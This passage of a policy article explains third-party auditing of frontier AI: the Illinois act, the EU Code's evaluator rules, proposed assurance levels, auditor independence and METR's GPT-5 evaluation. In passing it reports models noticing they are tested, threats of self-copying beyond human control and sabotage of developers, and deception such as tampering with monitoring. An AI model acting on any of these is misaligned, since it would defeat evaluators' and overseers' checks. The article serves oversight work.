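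The auditor must get "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The act doesn't specifically mention access to the model, so an auditor who wanted to rerun the hospital test would have to argue that access was necessary.

The signed report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also describe the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets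 and security details. Officials may therefore have to decide whether to sue without seeing the most important passage.

### External evaluators under the EU Code

The EU route requires outside testing of the model. Under the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), an evaluator is independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and reaches its conclusions free from the signatory's control. A firm that earned 60% of its income from one developer would struggle to meet that definition. It might still qualify in Illinois, because the act there bans a "financial interest" but doesn't define the term.

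Evaluators must also have relevant expertise and adequate access. Where appropriate, this access includes the model's reasoning, the version with the fewest safeguards, and technical data such as activations (the numbers a model computes internally). The Code describes at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. Signatories may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions without permission. This restriction makes it harder to train a model to pass the tests.

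The first exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must show three things for the risk in question:

- It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
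- No known difference in design, abilities or safeguards would materially increase the risk.

Suppose the company releases a smaller, cheaper version of its model that takes over the practice network in 30% of attempts, compared with 41% for the original. It could probably skip outside testing for cyberattacks if the other two conditions hold. A successor that succeeds in 55% of attempts would need that testing, but it might still be exempt from outside testing for manipulation if it is no better at manipulation than the original.

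The exemption saves evaluators from testing every minor version, but the developer decides whether it applies and runs the quick benchmarks itself. A model already on the market when the Code appeared in July 2025 can also serve as the reference, even if no outsider tested it. The main check is that the AI Office receives the developer's written justification in the Model Report and can challenge it.

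The second exemption covers a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A 20-business-day call followed by an evaluation of the same length takes eight weeks, so the company would need to open its call around the start of January for a launch in March.

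The Code also requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models for testing after release, unless the same exemption for similarly safe models applies. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of findings by no more than 30 business days.

### How much outsiders get to see

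Developers usually describe outside testing in a system card, the document they publish about a model's abilities and safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed outside testing as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the access an ordinary customer has. Some system cards mentioned outside evaluators without naming them, and many left out the methods. Evaluators mostly tested models and paid much less attention to how companies made decisions.

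The nonprofit METR had about three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini before their release in April 2025. It used simple agent software and warned that more work would probably have produced higher scores.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an even shorter engagement. Apollo Research received early versions on 24 and 26 January, less than two weeks before release. Its preliminary tests found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. The experiments needed to learn more would have taken too long, so Apollo gave no formal assessment, a fact that the description "tested by Apollo Research" would leave out.

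Developers reasonably reply that they keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so an evaluator who starts three months early may be testing something that customers will never use. The company can reduce this problem by letting evaluators build and debug their tests on its previous model, then run them on the new one in the last four weeks before launch. Brundage and colleagues suggest timing checks according to how quickly things change, with periodic reviews of management, a new review after each major release and automated monitoring of the model's behaviour.

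### Rules for the evaluators themselves

Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. The nonprofit develops standards for audits but does not perform them, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. It raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, The Decoder reported.

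*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, some internal documents, key staff | Differences between documents and actual practice | $300,000–600,000 |
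| AAL-2 | Several months or more | Some of the model's internals, test logs, release decisions, staff from several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, processes and relevant staff | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything above, plus hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

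The costs are rough estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 and the two higher levels in 2027 at the earliest. Many contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo, so they have an interest in more auditing.

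The levels are most useful as a warning against reading too much into a narrow audit. An auditor might correctly find that the public version of a model is well controlled. But if the company's own engineers use a more powerful version with fewer safeguards, readers can learn little from that finding about the company's overall risk.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of outside evaluators formed in late 2025, has a voluntary standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in third-party evaluations. An evaluator can refuse a job that doesn't meet the standard, but the developer can then look for a less strict evaluator.

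ISO/IEC 42006, a formal international standard published in July 2025, sets requirements for the firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, including how competent their auditors must be. A firm that meets it should be able to judge whether the invented company manages its AI work in an orderly way. Meeting the standard doesn't qualify the firm to judge a hacking test, or whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

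The Illinois act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but names none of these three documents. Until courts or regulators settle what the phrase means for frontier AI, the company should ask its auditor to state which standard it used and what level of assurance it provided.

### Who pays and who chooses

Under the Illinois act, the developer hires and pays the auditor. A fixed fee removes the most direct incentive to be lenient, but an auditor that wants to be rehired the next year still has a reason to go easy on the developer. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two corporate collapses, as warnings about auditors that depend on a few large clients. They recommend disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers.

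Companies also pay their financial auditors, and investors still find the audits useful, but those auditors work under detailed standards and an oversight body that can punish them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. The nonprofit coalition Partnership on AI recommends professional associations that vet their members, investigate complaints and expel members when appropriate.

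An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum could start. This would make an evaluator less dependent on one client, though the forum's members are developers the evaluators would assess.

Evaluators that take no payment from developers still depend on them for access. METR, for example, needed developers' permission even though it said in 2025 that it had taken no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, apart from using free computing credits. For required audits, the better remedy would be for the state to assign an auditor from an approved list, at the developer's expense, so that the developer could not replace a strict auditor with a lenient one.

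### What evaluators and staff may disclose

Evaluators usually work under confidential contracts, and Brundage and colleagues note that regulators and the public rarely see the terms. A contract can keep dangerous details secret without letting the developer edit the conclusions. Readers of an evaluation need to know whether the contract let the developer edit its conclusions.

Evaluators also depend on what a developer's staff feel free to tell them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press covered the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI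 risks* (2026).

The three dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communication with METR, and he said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether the researchers disclosed something they should have protected or OpenAI punished normal cooperation with an evaluator. A developer needs confidentiality rules, even for people whose job is to help evaluators. But if employees don't know what they're allowed to share, they may avoid answering awkward questions, and the evaluator won't know what it missed.

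The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* protects safety staff who report to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. This protection does not mention reports to an outside evaluator or even to the auditor that the act requires. The invented company should fill this gap in its contracts by listing what staff may share, naming someone who can quickly settle doubtful cases, and promising not to punish staff for answers given in good faith within those rules.

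### The shortage of qualified firms

An audit of frontier AI may need people who understand hacking, biology, machine learning and corporate records, and few organisations have all of them. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the law's timetable gave the field about a year and a half to build this expertise. About 13 months of that remain.

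Supporters of the law expect the requirement to create the auditing market, since firms have little reason to train auditors before anyone must hire them. That is plausible, but the first audits may be poor. The maximum fine for a first missed audit is $1 million, about the estimated cost of an AAL-2 audit, so the fine alone gives a developer little reason to pay for a thorough one.

Accreditation could help buyers tell good firms from bad ones. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation has accredited a first group of AI testing firms after checking their technical competence, operational readiness and finances. Illinois has no equivalent. The company should start looking for an auditor in early 2027 and pay for a trial audit of the framework California already requires it to have. That would leave time to correct weak records before an auditor has to report on them and the company has to publish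 the findings.

### Judging an outside report

Readers can assess any outside report with the same questions. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends checking an evaluation's purpose and the kind of use it represents, such as an ordinary customer or a malicious expert. The table adds questions about access, independence and uncertainty, and applies them to METR's August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.

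| Question | METR's report on GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| What did the evaluator want to find out? | Whether GPT-5 could cause a catastrophe by greatly speeding up AI research, by operating and copying itself beyond human control, or by sabotaging AI developers |
| Which job did it do? | It ran its own tests and reviewed background information from OpenAI. It did not audit OpenAI's compliance with its safety framework |
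| What did it see? | The model, its reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to questions about its development |
| What did it take on trust? | That the OpenAI staff who answered were honest and well informed |
| What was the main result, and how certain was it? | GPT-5 could complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 17 minutes. The 95% interval ran from about one hour to four and a half |
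| What could have distorted the result? | The model sometimes recognised that it was in a test |
| Who paid, and who controlled publication? | METR took no payment for its evaluations. It signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report |
| How far does the conclusion reach? | METR judged the three dangers unlikely for GPT-5. It did not assess biological weapons, and the result does not cover later models |

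The report does well on most of these questions. METR named the dangers it assessed, gave a margin of uncertainty and said which evidence came from OpenAI. Its conclusion also rested on more than one kind of evidence, so a single faulty test would not have overturned it.

The weak point of METR's GPT-5 evaluation was publication, because OpenAI's communications department had to approve the report. METR disclosed this requirement and said that none of the other reports on its website had needed such approval. OpenAI had shared sensitive information, which is a good reason to check a draft for secrets but a poor reason to let a communications department block publication. A reader can reasonably use the report as evidence about GPT-5's abilities, but it is weaker evidence that METR was free to publish an unfavourable verdict. A customer relying on a similar report should ask the evaluator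 to confirm in writing whether the developer requested changes to the conclusions and whether the evaluator made them.
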